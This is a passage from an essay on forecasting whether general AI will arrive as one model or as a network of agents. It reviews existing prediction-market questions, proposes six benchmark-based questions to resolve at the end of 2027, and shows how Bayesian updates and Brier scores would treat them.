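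The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI differently, as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. If such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. A network could qualify, but one made up of many companies' agents might have no seller, and so might not count as commercially available. A team of agents could also exceed the cost limit. If one agent cost twice as much as a person, a team costing five times as much as that agent would cost ten times as much as a person.

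Forecasting groups seem not to have asked whether AGI will arrive as one model or as a network of agents. Metaculus asks who will develop the first AGI and whether the developer will be part of a for-profit corporation (87 per cent) or a government project (11 per cent). The Metaculus community gave 95 per cent to Barnett's question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44 per cent, but its rules are written as if the first AGI will be a model. Another Manifold market defines AGI as "a single artificially intelligent model", which excludes a network.

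The closest question is Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*, which stood at 89 per cent before its July 2026 deadline. Any published win by two or more collaborating agents on any recognised benchmark was enough for a yes. One trader cited a Microsoft system of more than 100 agents that had scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the best single model scored 83.1. The trader would have reconsidered if the rules had required equal computing budgets, or different models instead of parallel runs of one. Those conditions would have made the answer informative. Without them, the chance of a yes might have been 95 per cent if general AI were arriving as one model and 99 per cent if it were arriving as a network of agents, a likelihood ratio of only 1.04.

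Scaffolds cause similar trouble. In Manifold's market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the creator wasn't sure how to resolve the question if a third party reached 50 per cent with a scaffold around another company's model. The result could count for the model's developer, count for "Other" or not count at all. The creator leaned towards counting only plain models, but one trader doubted that anyone could define scaffolding objectively.

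People can use prediction markets to forecast what kind of system will hold a record. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* listed statements about the leading system at the end of 2025. The statement that it belonged to OpenAI's GPT family resolved yes, and the one that it knew only a narrow domain resolved no. But the statement that it had more than a trillion parameters resolved "N/A", probably because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the number. A question about how many agents a system uses could resolve "N/A" for the same reason.

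### Six questions for the end of 2027

The following questions would be more informative. Each should resolve on 31 December 2027, but should be voided rather than resolved "no" if the source stops publishing or the developer doesn't disclose which models it used.

| Measure and threshold | Data source | If yes, update |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of different developers' models lead at least 4 of the 19 leaderboards listed in December 2026 besides Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Snorkel AI | Towards different agents |
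| On at least 2,000 tasks at equal cost, a mixed team beats both the best single agent and a team of copies by at least 3 points, with both 95 per cent intervals above zero | The first study published in 2027 with that size and design | Strongly towards different agents |
| On the 50 web apps, the top-scoring model's team beats a single agent that costs at least as much by 5 points or more | Vals AI, if it repeats its test | Towards copies |
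| The best single model in a plain scaffold is no more than 1 point behind the best mixture on the newest version that lists both | Terminal-Bench leaderboard | Away from different agents |
| The top system uses models from at least two developers | ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard | Slightly towards different agents |
| At least 2 of the 10 models that process the most tokens in December are specialised for one domain | OpenRouter | Slightly towards different agents |

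Mixtures led one of those 19 leaderboards in December 2026, and none of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in late October was specialised. The question about mixed teams uses only the first eligible study, because otherwise someone could keep testing until a team won by luck.

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that three entries from Torchcast, which uses a proprietary multi-agent design, led the preliminary leaderboard. "Multi-agent" could mean several copies of one model, so a win would count as evidence for a network only if Torchcast disclosed which models it uses. Systems reach the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so an entry must be submitted by 11 November 2027 to appear there by the end of that year.

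Suppose the mixed team has a 35 per cent chance of winning at equal cost if different agents will reach general AI first, and a 10 per cent chance under either other hypothesis. A forecaster who gives different agents a 16 per cent chance would move to 40 per cent if the team wins, but only down to 12 per cent if it does not. For the question about specialised models, where the corresponding chances of a yes are 20 and 15 per cent, a yes would move her only to about 20 per cent. The answers will also be related, since one strong model could decide several leaderboard questions at once, so she should group them as before.

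The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts turn out to be. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of yes, and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. On average, people get their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

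On the mixed-team question, the forecaster at 16 per cent for different agents should give a yes a probability of 0.35 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 0.84, or 14 per cent. Someone at 80 per cent for different agents should give it 30 per cent. If the answer is no, the first forecaster scores 0.02 and the second scores 0.09. If it is yes, they score 0.74 and 0.49.

Their views of the path differ greatly, but their forecasts are fairly close. Even if different agents are going to reach general AI first, the answer will be no 65 per cent of the time, which gives the forecaster who doubted they would the better score. Averaged over both answers, the forecaster who was right about the path would lead by only about 0.04, so six questions are far too few to show whose view was better. Gaps between good forecasters can be much smaller. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test on 177 past Metaculus questions in which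 an AI system scored 0.0934, after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, and the human crowd scored 0.0952.
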